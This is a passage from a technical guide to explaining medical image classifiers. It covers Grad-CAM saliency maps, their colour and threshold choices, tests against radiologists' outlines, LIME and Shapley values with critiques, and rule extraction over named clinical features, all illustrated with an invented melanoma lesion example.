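Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values from their saliency maps because, in everyday photographs, those values probably belong to another object, such as a dog beside the cat being classified. But a dermatologist diagnosing melanoma also needs the evidence against it. A team can recover some of that evidence by making a second map for the competing class, "harmless mole".

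The enlargement in step 4 makes the mask look more precise than it is. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the final grid had 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell would be about 143 pixels wide. Interpolation smooths these blocks into a blob whose edge does not indicate the edge of a lesion.

The main choice in Grad-CAM is which layer to compute the map from. Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail, and they found that maps from earlier layers separated the classes less well. Most developers use the last convolutional layer without testing another.

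*Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Grad-CAM maps with clinicians. Eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists looked for fractures in 18 cropped X-rays of vertebrae, each shown with the AI's advice and a map. Half the maps came from the last convolutional stage and half from the one before it, which gives finer detail. Accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher with the finer maps. It was 13.4 points higher when the AI reported a fracture but 5.9 points lower when the AI reported none, though that drop could be due to chance. Clinicians with more than five years' experience gained 6.9 points from the finer maps, compared with 1.3 for the others.

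One case, a rare fracture that runs backwards through the vertebra, suggests why. The finer map marked a telltale bend at the front of the bone. The last-stage map mostly marked the spinous process, the bony projection at the back, which this type of fracture doesn't involve. An experienced surgeon can use a precise landmark like that bend, but a novice may do just as well with a rough location.

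Some of the difference between the two kinds of map may come from the cases, because each kind accompanied a different set of nine X-rays, although the clinicians rated the two sets as similarly complex. Oddly, the 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 4.5 to 5.9 points and excludes the observed 4.1. All the participants saw a map for every case, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than no map. Famiglini and colleagues expect the best layer to vary with the task and the network. A reasonable response is to generate maps from two layers for a few familiar cases and let the intended readers compare them.

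### Colours and thresholds

Most software rescales each mask so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. Every mask then has a hot spot, even if nothing in the image affected the prediction much. The same red can also represent a large influence in one patient and a tiny one in another. If readers will compare patients, the team should use the same scale for every image or print the values.

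A threshold turns a saliency map's colours into an outline or box. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. A higher threshold would shrink the box, and keeping only the largest area could leave out a second lesion. Geiger and colleagues capped their maps at the 99.9th percentile so that a few extreme pixels wouldn't dominate the picture.

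The same colour can also mean opposite things in different maps. Some occlusion maps colour each region by the probability that remains after covering it, so the most important region has the lowest value. In Selvaraju and colleagues' figures, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps. A clinician who switches between two such maps without a legend will misread one of them.

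Famiglini and colleagues compared two colour schemes. One group of clinicians saw the usual red-blue scale with the AI's diagnosis in text. The other saw red maps for "fracture" and blue maps for "no fracture", which a physician in an earlier experiment had suggested would be more intuitive. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher with the usual scale, and 9.7 points higher among the less experienced clinicians. Familiarity may explain this, as the researchers suggest, but the second group also had to infer the diagnosis from the colour, which may have mattered as much as the colour scheme itself.

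### What a reader learns from a mask

Many masks don't show what the classifier detected in an area or whether the area counted for or against the diagnosis. Gradient maps usually lose the sign, and Grad-CAM removes negative values. Occlusion and integrated gradients keep the sign, but the display can still drop it.

Signed maps can still be hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found that the edges of the lesions counted towards the predicted grade and the interiors counted against it, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A retina specialist would learn that the network didn't respond to the lesion as a whole, but would still have to guess whether it detected sharpness, contrast or shape. On a one-colour overlay, the same result would probably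 look like a correctly located lesion.

### Comparing masks with radiologists' outlines

One way to test a saliency mask is to compare it with the region an expert would mark. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight techniques this way on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and one with boxes around pneumonia. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. They scored the masks by the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 when the brightest pixels fill the marked region and stay within it.

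| What marked the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest technique (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best technique (XRAI, which scores regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the outlines or boxes from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The specialised networks had an advantage because they learned from outlines or boxes that the classifiers never received. The average mask is a more informative comparison. It is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray, yet only XRAI beat it on either disease. Grad-CAM was no better than the average mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia.

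The masks were also unstable. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the pneumothorax images and compared the two sets of masks on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176. If a hospital installs a retrained version of its classifier, the masks could therefore change even if the accuracy stays the same.

A later study compared seven techniques with human readers on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the test images, and three others outlined them again. Grad-CAM generally came closest of the seven to the first two radiologists' outlines, but on average its overlap with them was 24% worse than the other three radiologists'. For lung lesions it was 76% worse, and small or irregularly shaped findings were generally the hardest to locate. Grad-CAM did better than the human readers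 on consolidation and atelectasis, both changes in the lung tissue. The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the brightest point of the mask lay on the device in only about 36% of cases.

These tests used networks that are now several years old, but newer work hasn't overturned their main result. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The paper used these maps as a contrast to its own model and relied on one rater, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that every map missed the core. Geiger and colleagues' healthy baselines modestly improved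 the overlap.

A patient with multiple sclerosis may have dozens of lesions, and an ordinary saliency map mixes the evidence for all of them. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2026) adapts gradient and Grad-CAM-type maps to networks that outline lesions, so that each map explains one lesion and keeps its numerical values. Such maps suit a radiologist who doubts a single new lesion on a follow-up scan.

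A serious objection to all of these localisation tests is that a mask that misses the lesion may accurately reflect a classifier that didn't use the lesion. If a network recognises support devices partly from the kind of patient who has them, a mask that highlights other areas is working correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a milder version of this objection in 2017, when their map for a photograph of a butterfly also marked the leaf beneath it, which may have helped the network. Overlap with an outline measures plausibility, and a low score can't show whether the classifier, the mask or both are at fault.

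That objection doesn't justify relying on the masks, because a high score doesn't prove faithfulness either. XRAI scored highest on both of Arun and colleagues' collections, but its masks changed too little when the researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones. A clinician who only wants to find the disease also has no need to know why a mask missed it. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for that purpose. Its output may be more accurate, but it doesn't show how a separate classifier reached its diagnosis.

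When a mask misses the lesion, occlusion can often help show whether the mask is wrong or the classifier is relying on the wrong area. The team covers the lesion and records the probability, then uncovers it and covers the area that the mask marked. If only the second patch lowers the probability, the mask was probably right and the classifier has a problem. If only the first does, the mask is probably wrong. Neither result is conclusive, because the patch itself can disturb the classifier. Geiger and colleagues had this problem when they replaced pixels in order of importance. Even maps restricted to the experts' outlines did poorly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were using information outside the outlines or reacting to the altered images.

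## Compute feature importance and Shapley values

Occlusion covers one region at a time, and the drops in probability it measures don't add up to the total change. Feature importance techniques instead hide regions in many combinations and reduce the results to one number per region. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, and Shapley values average each region's effect across the combinations.

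### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME works with any type of model because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image and grey out a random set of superpixels in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
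5. Show the reader the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

The fit in step 4 chooses the coefficients w that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible in copy z and 0 if it is grey, f(z) is the classifier's probability for that copy, and D(x, z) is the copy's distance from the original image x. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, the software first selects a limited number of superpixels (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' example with photographs) and fits only their coefficients. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

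The invented lesion has only eight combinations, so LIME can use all of them. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.425 for the veil, 0.275 for the pigment network and 0.125 for the ruler mark. If each hidden region halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 0.456, 0.289 and 0.122, even though the classifier hasn't changed. For the full image, the two fitted models give 0.875 and 0.893, slightly below the classifier's 0.90.

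More copies make the coefficients steadier. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proved that with enough copies they settle close to fixed values, and that these values make sense for simple shape detectors. But more copies don't help if the classifier responds to something that superpixels can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", which hiding patches cannot explain. A skin classifier that responds to a camera's overall colour cast would cause the same problem. LIME can also fail when the classifier's behaviour near the image is far from linear, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing that to the user. For the lesion, the equal-weight model is never off by more than 0.075, which is accurate enough for a ranking.

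### The Shapley calculation

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For an image, the players are the regions and the winnings are the rise in probability. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP as a common framework for LIME and five other methods, with Shapley values as the measure of importance. The value of feature i is

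$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all n features, S is any subset of F without i, and v(S) is the probability when only the features in S are visible. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average amount that i adds to the probability when the features are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

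Three regions have six orders. The invented table supplies all the probabilities, starting from 0.10 with nothing visible.

| Order of revealing | Added by V (veil) | Added by N (network) | Added by R (ruler mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, N, R | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| V, R, N | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| N, V, R | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| N, R, V | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| R, V, N | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| R, N, V | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
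| Average | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.117 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too. The veil accounts for about 52% of the rise, the network for 33% and the ruler mark for 15%.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has four properties, which Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, restate for explanations. In plain words:

- The values add up to the full change in the output.
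- Features that always have the same effect get the same value.
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If a system averages the outputs of several classifiers, each feature's value is the average of its values for those classifiers.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, which includes consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the value assigned to that feature must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this.

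Occlusion measures a feature's effect only when it comes last in an order, with every other feature already visible. This can exaggerate the influence of features that work together. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictitious patient with a 31.9% risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach, as calculated by QCancer, a risk calculator for general practitioners. Resetting one factor at a time to a healthy value lowers the risk by 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for smoking and 11.3 for loss of appetite. Each figure is correct, but they add up to more than 110 points, which exceeds the patient's total risk of 31.9%.

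### What counts as a feature

The formula works for any list of features, but the choice of features largely determines whether a clinician can use the result. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Unit | Output | What a dermatologist can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | "Pixel (212, 148): +0.0003" | Practically nothing |
| Superpixel | "Superpixel 14: +0.12" | The location, once the software outlines the patch |
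| Measured feature | "Lesion diameter, 7 mm: +0.12" | The measurement, and whether this size should raise suspicion |
| Named clinical feature | "Blue-white veil: +0.42" | Whether the veil is there, and whether it is a good reason |

Single pixels are a poor choice of feature even when the Shapley values are shown as a coloured map. Teneggi and colleagues found that, on blood smears of 1,200 × 1,600 pixels, the maps from two pixel-based SHAP methods looked empty because the marked pixels were too small to see.

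Superpixels are visible, but the algorithm that draws their boundaries uses no knowledge of dermatology. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a case study with biological images, calls the segmentation "crucial" to the explanation and notes that LIME uses the Quick-Shift algorithm by default. Suppose a boundary cuts the invented lesion's veil in two, and the classifier responds to the veil only when both halves are visible. Each half then gets a Shapley value of 0.225, the network gets 0.242 and the ruler mark 0.108. The network is now the highest-scoring patch, and the veil's total has risen from 0.417 to 0.450, although the classifier has not changed. A team should therefore check the segmentation before looking at the scores, and merge patches that belong to one clinical sign.

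Measured features such as diameter, volume and texture, which radiologists call radiomic features, are much easier to check. Software can cover a ruler mark, but it can't hide a lesion's diameter and leave the lesion in view. To give the diameter a Shapley value, the team therefore needs a model that takes the diameter as an input, and the value describes that model. If an image network makes the diagnosis and a second model, based on measurements, supplies the explanation, "lesion diameter: +0.12" may have little to do with the network's diagnosis. The same applies to named clinical features, unless the classifier itself scores them first and computes the diagnosis from those scores.

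### What replaces a missing feature

What replaces the removed parts of an image matters for LIME, as it does for occlusion. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* argues that LIME's greyed-out images are unrealistic and proposes a variant in which a generative model fills the removed parts with plausible content.

SHAP defines v(S) as the classifier's expected output over the images that could occur, given the visible regions. This expectation is hard to compute, so most software treats the features as independent and fills the hidden regions from other images, regardless of what the visible regions look like. Teneggi and colleagues simplify further by filling the hidden regions with the average of the training images.

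A shortcut's Shapley value can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose the software fills the ruler region from other images, and one in five of the fillings contains a ruler mark. Hiding the mark then removes it only 80% of the time, and its Shapley value falls from 0.117 to 0.093. A shortcut therefore gets less credit in any one patient when it is more common in the filling images. SHAP's original definition can cause the opposite error. If ruler marks usually accompany melanomas, a visible ruler mark makes melanoma more likely in the hidden regions, so the mark can get credit even if the classifier ignores rulers. The safest filling for finding shortcuts is one that is certain not to contain the suspected feature.

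### Avoiding 2ⁿ evaluations

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, which means 2ⁿ runs for n features. Even for an image of 10 × 10 pixels, with each pixel as a feature, this would take tens of trillions of years at a billion runs per second. All practical methods therefore sample the combinations, use the structure of the network, or restrict the problem.

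Sampling is the simplest way to estimate Shapley values. The software draws random orderings of the features, reveals the features one at a time in each ordering, and averages how much each one changes the classifier's output. With 50 superpixels, each ordering takes about 50 runs of the classifier, so a thousand orderings take about 50,000 runs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy. It performs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. If M is the number of features and |z| the number visible in a copy, the weight is

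$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full image, which forces the fitted model to match both exactly. With these weights, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. For the invented lesion, the other six combinations all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit can be done by hand. The first step is to average what each region adds on its own with what the image loses when only that region is hidden. This gives 0.40 for the veil, 0.25 for the network and 0.10 for the ruler mark, a total of 0.75. The total has to be 0.80, so the regression adds a third of the missing 0.05 to each value, which gives 0.417, 0.267 and 0.117. With more regions, the software has to sample combinations, and the results become approximate.

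Gradient-based versions are faster because they use the network's internal computations. GradientExplainer averages integrated gradients over many reference images. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and passes them backwards from layer to layer, approximating the network as linear. Both produce scores for pixels, which still have to be added up over regions.

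Teneggi and colleagues designed a hierarchical method, h-Shap, for images in which a small finding decides the label. It divides the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 runs of the classifier. It then discards the quadrants that score near zero and repeats the process on the others until it reaches a patch size the user sets. Finding one 32-pixel patch in an image 1,024 pixels square takes five rounds of division, or at most 80 runs.

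A test of h-Shap used a network that detects trophozoites, a growth stage of the malaria parasite, in blood smears. The test compared each method's maps with boxes around the infected cells in 112 smears that the network had correctly labelled positive. The h-Shap maps matched the boxes better than those of the other Shapley methods and were 10 to 100 times faster to compute. Only Grad-CAM was faster than h-Shap, but its maps were less accurate.

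h-Shap's speed depends on the assumption that one positive patch makes the whole image positive. This is true of a blood smear, where a single infected cell is enough for a positive result, but not of the invented lesion, where no region reaches the 0.5 threshold alone. The h-Shap map also gives every relevant patch the same score, so it shows a haematologist where the infected cells are but can't show a dermatologist how much the veil counted compared with the pigment network. The method can fail if the patches are much smaller than the finding, or if the finding crosses a border between quadrants.

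Approximate Shapley values are hard to check against exact ones on a real network. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the two on models simple enough for exact calculation and found that SHAP almost never ranked the features in the same order as the exact values. Some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about the data, since their exact values treat all inputs as equally likely. A team can at least run the software twice with different random samples and check whether the ranking stays the same.

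### Can exact values mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue, more fundamentally, that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. By their logical definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They found classifiers in which some irrelevant features have Shapley values above zero and some relevant ones have values of exactly zero.

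Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features, here called A and B, each either on or off. The output is 1 whenever A is on. When A is off, the output is 1.5 with B on and −0.5 with B off. When both are on, A alone guarantees the output, yet the Shapley value is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Learning first that A is on raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning it after learning that B is on lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25, so the two changes cancel out. B gets its credit from its effect on inputs where A is off, even though A is on in this case.

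To find out how common such faults are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four on-off features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for about 10% of all inputs across these functions, and an irrelevant feature ranked above all the others for only about 0.16%. Real classifiers are not random samples of four-feature functions, so these percentages don't predict error rates in a clinic.

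One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not a flaw. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues in response that the feature most important to a prediction can score zero, while the highest score can go to a feature that plays no part in any explanation and can't help to change the prediction. Advocates had justified the method by claiming that any effect of a feature would show up in its score. The paper's argument is convincing when a display presents the scores as reasons for this patient's diagnosis, but weaker when it presents them as contributions relative to an average image, because these are supposed to depend on other images.

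The critics later narrowed their complaint to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value v(S) to each set S of features. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but fault this function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats that diagnosis. Létoffé and colleagues mainly propose setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the label and to 0 otherwise. In the invented lesion, a set guarantees "melanoma" exactly when it contains the veil and at least one of the network and the ruler mark. The new Shapley values are 0.667 for the veil and 0.167 each for the network and the ruler mark.

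The ruler mark therefore affects the label as much as the irregular network does. The ordinary values of 0.117 and 0.267 don't show this, because they divide up the probability. A dermatologist weighing the evidence may prefer the ordinary values, but a safety reviewer should see both sets of values.

The new values take a lot of computation for large models, and they are hard to compute even for some types of model whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a modification of the SHAP software that needs little computation, which replaces the classifier's output with whether the label stays the same. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But the trees came from earlier work on this fault, and the modification is not guaranteed to avoid it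 in general.

### Scores as predictions of what would happen

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a score of zero doesn't reliably mean that the model ignores a feature, and that a positive score doesn't reliably mean that more of the feature would raise the output, although many users read scores this way. The proof applies to any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

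The proof uses the fact that the scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the patient's case. Altering the model only far from the case can give a feature any score without changing how the model behaves near the case. A user who sees only the score therefore can't do better than guessing whether the output would respond to a small change in the feature.

In an example from Lundberg and Lee's paper, a patient's sickness score is 5 with fever alone or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, the average of the 5 points it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. Yet curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide the credit between the symptoms, their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME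 or another method. Shapley values may therefore match people's sense of fair credit and still give the wrong idea of what would happen if a symptom went away.

The theorem covers every model that a reasonably large network could represent, and networks trained on real data might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tabular and image data. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on the simpler tabular data, but on images they were no better than guessing. The image results are less worrying for clinicians because each feature was a single pixel and the changes were small. Using larger regions doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the theorem also extends to groups of features. However, it doesn't directly cover regions that are only ever visible or hidden, because it assumes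 features that can take more than a few values.

Bilodeau and colleagues note exceptions, such as linear models and extremely small changes, for which the gradient is reliable. For other cases, they recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on the changed input. The dermatologist's question about the ruler mark needs one such run, which gives 0.80. Subtracting the ruler mark's Shapley value from 0.90 gives 0.783, which is close. Doing the same for the veil gives 0.483, but the model's actual output without the veil is 0.40. An interface can use Shapley values to show how credit for the prediction is divided among the features, but it should answer "what if" questions by running the model on the changed input.

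### What users make of the numbers

Clinicians have mostly encountered SHAP in work on tabular data, such as symptoms and laboratory results. *Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies, found that SHAP was the most popular method for tabular health records, while attention maps and Grad-CAM-type methods were common in imaging.

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions about invented cases before and after seeing AI advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the results alone or with SHAP. This supports translating the numbers into clinical language, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because a persuasive explanation can also lead clinicians to accept wrong advice.

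Rago and colleagues compared SHAP and occlusion explanations of the QCancer calculator in a study of 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The occlusion explanations were either bar charts or sentences, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111% (relative to no indigestion)". The SHAP explanations were all bar charts, because the researchers couldn't find a wording that was both accurate and understandable. Both groups felt that they understood occlusion better overall, but only the text version was clearly ahead of the SHAP charts, so the advantage may have come from the sentences rather than from occlusion. The students also trusted occlusion charts more than SHAP charts, and format can't explain that difference.

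Both methods looked weaker on a multiple-choice question about what a percentage in the explanation meant. For SHAP, neither group reliably picked the right definition more often than chance. The medical students beat chance for occlusion, but a direct comparison showed no clear difference between the methods. Experienced clinicians may also read a risk chart differently than medical students do.

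The cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts, particularly the bars and colours, and many said the results matched their clinical experience. One expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most and was pleased to see it at the top. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to how the model works. Several participants initially found the axis labels and units unclear, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Participants also asked for normal ranges beside the measurements, which would be easy to add for a feature such as lesion diameter but impossible for a superpixel.

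None of these three user studies tested Shapley maps of images with expert readers. Teneggi and colleagues used medical images, but they compared their maps with boxes around cells, not with the decisions of people who read smears. A team would have to test on its own task whether such a map helps a radiologist or dermatologist reach a better diagnosis.

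## Extract decision rules over named clinical features

A decision rule shows which combinations of features are enough for a melanoma label, which Shapley values don't. For the invented lesion, the rule "melanoma if the veil is present together with the network or the ruler mark" reproduces all eight of the classifier's decisions, including the melanoma label when the veil and ruler mark are present without an irregular network.

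Researchers originally devised rule extraction for shallow neural networks. Hayashi (2019), in *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning*, counts about 30 years of work on extracting rules from these networks. Medical image classifiers are much deeper, but some newer methods need only a classifier's outputs, so they can work with networks of any depth.

### From sampled cases to a rule

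Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues introduced one such method, LORE (local rule-based explanations), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018).

1. Generate about 1,000 artificial cases that resemble the case at hand.
2. Label each one with the classifier, and keep a balance between cases with the same label as the original and cases with the other label.
3. Fit a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features, to those labels.
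4. Follow the path that the original case takes through the tree. The conditions along that path form the rule.
5. Find the paths that end in the other label, and keep those that require the fewest changes to the case. These are the counter-rules.

A genetic algorithm carries out the first two steps together. It starts with copies of the original case x, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and keeps the highest-scoring results. For the half that should share the original's label, the score of an artificial case z is

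$$\text{fitness}(z)=I_{b(z)=b(x)}+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-I_{z=x}$$

Here b is the classifier's label, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and each I is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A case earns a point for having the same label as the original and up to a point for being close to it, and loses a point for being an exact copy. In the other half, cases earn the first point for having a different label.

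In Guidotti and colleagues' example, a classifier refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old without a job or a car. The rule is "if age is at most 25, there is no job and the amount is over 5,000, then deny". One counter-rule grants the loan to an applicant with a clerk's job and a car.

For the invented lesion, the tree would split on the veil first, because the veil separates the labels best. The label is never melanoma without a veil. If there is a veil, the tree could split next on either the network or the ruler mark, since they separate the labels equally well. If it splits on the network, the lesion follows the path "if V and N, then melanoma". The counter-rule is "if no V, then not melanoma", because the only other way to change the label is to remove both the network and the ruler mark.

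Neither rule includes the ruler mark. If the tree had split on the ruler mark first, the rule would have been "if V and R, then melanoma", and a dermatologist would have noticed the problem at once. A team checking a classifier for shortcuts should read every branch that ends in melanoma. Combining those branches gives the complete rule, V and (N or R).

Another method produces anchors, which *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes as rules that keep the decision the same however the other features change. Both "V and N" and "V and R" are anchors for the invented lesion, so a single anchor can omit the ruler mark in the same way.

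### Coverage, length and agreement

Three measures help a team compare rules. Coverage is the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions, length is the number of conditions, and agreement, also called fidelity, is how often the rule and the classifier give the same label. In the last column of the table, every case outside the rule counts as "not melanoma".

| Rule for melanoma | Length | Coverage | Agreement where it applies | Agreement on all rows |
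|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| V and N | 2 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 |
| V and (N or R) | 3 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

The rule "V and N" fails on only one row, which has the veil and the ruler mark but no network. If only 2% of a hospital's photographs matched that row, the rule could reach 98% agreement and still omit the shortcut. A team should examine the cases where the rule fails as well as count them.

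Longer rules usually agree better with the classifier but are harder to read. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which extracts rules from images of the digestive tract, cites a limit of seven conditions, plus or minus two.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on tables of income, reoffending and credit data. On the credit data, the local trees scored 0.988 for agreement with the classifier, compared with 0.571 for a single tree covering all cases. But they measured the local trees on the same artificial cases they had used to fit them. For the original case, the tree gave a different label from the classifier about 7% of the time. An interface should withhold the rule when the two labels differ.

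A rule also depends on the classifier's threshold. At 0.5, the invented classifier follows "V and (N or R)". At 0.7 it follows "V and N", which omits the ruler mark, and at 0.35 it follows "V or (N and R)". If a tool sorts lesions into low, medium and high risk, the team needs a rule for each boundary.

A rule does not distinguish between lesions that have the same label but different probabilities, such as 0.60 and 0.90. The complete rule therefore meets only the part of the dermatologist's acceptance test that concerns the label, so the interface must also show the probabilities with and without the ruler mark.

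### Named features instead of pixels

Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE for tables, where every column already has a meaning. A rule over pixels might begin "if pixel (212, 148) is darker than 90 and pixel (213, 148) is darker than 85". Describing a veil would take a great many such conditions, and a slight movement of the camera would shift the veil to different pixels.

Using a network's internal measurements makes the rule shorter but not much more useful. *A novel explainable AI framework for medical image classification* extracts rules from statistics of those measurements, such as their mean and skewness, which clinicians don't look for in a lesion. ABELE's rules also apply to a compressed code of the image rather than to clinical features.

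A better remedy is to predict named clinical features first and extract rules over those. If the hospital already has a classifier, the team can train a separate network to score the features, run both networks on many images, and fit a decision tree that predicts the classifier's labels from the feature scores. The tree's rules show which features accompany a melanoma label. The classifier may be responding to something else that tends to appear with those features, so the team still has to cover or alter them in the images and rerun the classifier.

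The other option is to build the features into the classifier, as a concept bottleneck model does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes such a model as a concept encoder and a label predictor. The encoder scores each named feature in the image, and the label predictor computes the diagnosis from the scores. Clinicians can correct the scores. If the encoder misses bone spurs on an X-ray, for example, a radiologist can enter that they are present and let the model recompute the diagnosis. But most of these models combine the scores with weights, so they still don't provide if-then rules.

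### The Concept Rule Learner

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, added rules to the bottleneck. Their Concept Rule Learner processes an image in four stages:

1. A convolutional network estimates the probability of each named feature.
2. A binariser turns each probability into 1 (present) or 0 (absent).
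3. Two logical layers combine these values. Some nodes compute AND, others compute OR, and the connections between nodes spell out the rules.
4. Each rule that the image satisfies adds its weight to the score of each class, and the highest score decides the diagnosis.

Yes-or-no connections have no gradient, so ordinary training can't adjust them. During training, Gao and colleagues therefore pair the logical layers with a continuous version, in which an AND node computes

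$$\mathrm{AND}(n,w)=P\Big(\prod_j\big(1-w_j(1-n_j)\big)\Big),\qquad P(x)=\frac{1}{1-\log x}$$

Here nⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of its connection to the node. If wⱼ is 0, the factor is 1 and the node ignores the feature. If wⱼ is 1, the factor equals nⱼ, so one absent feature makes the product zero. The function P keeps the gradient from vanishing when the product has many factors. A penalty on the connections limits the complexity of the rules.

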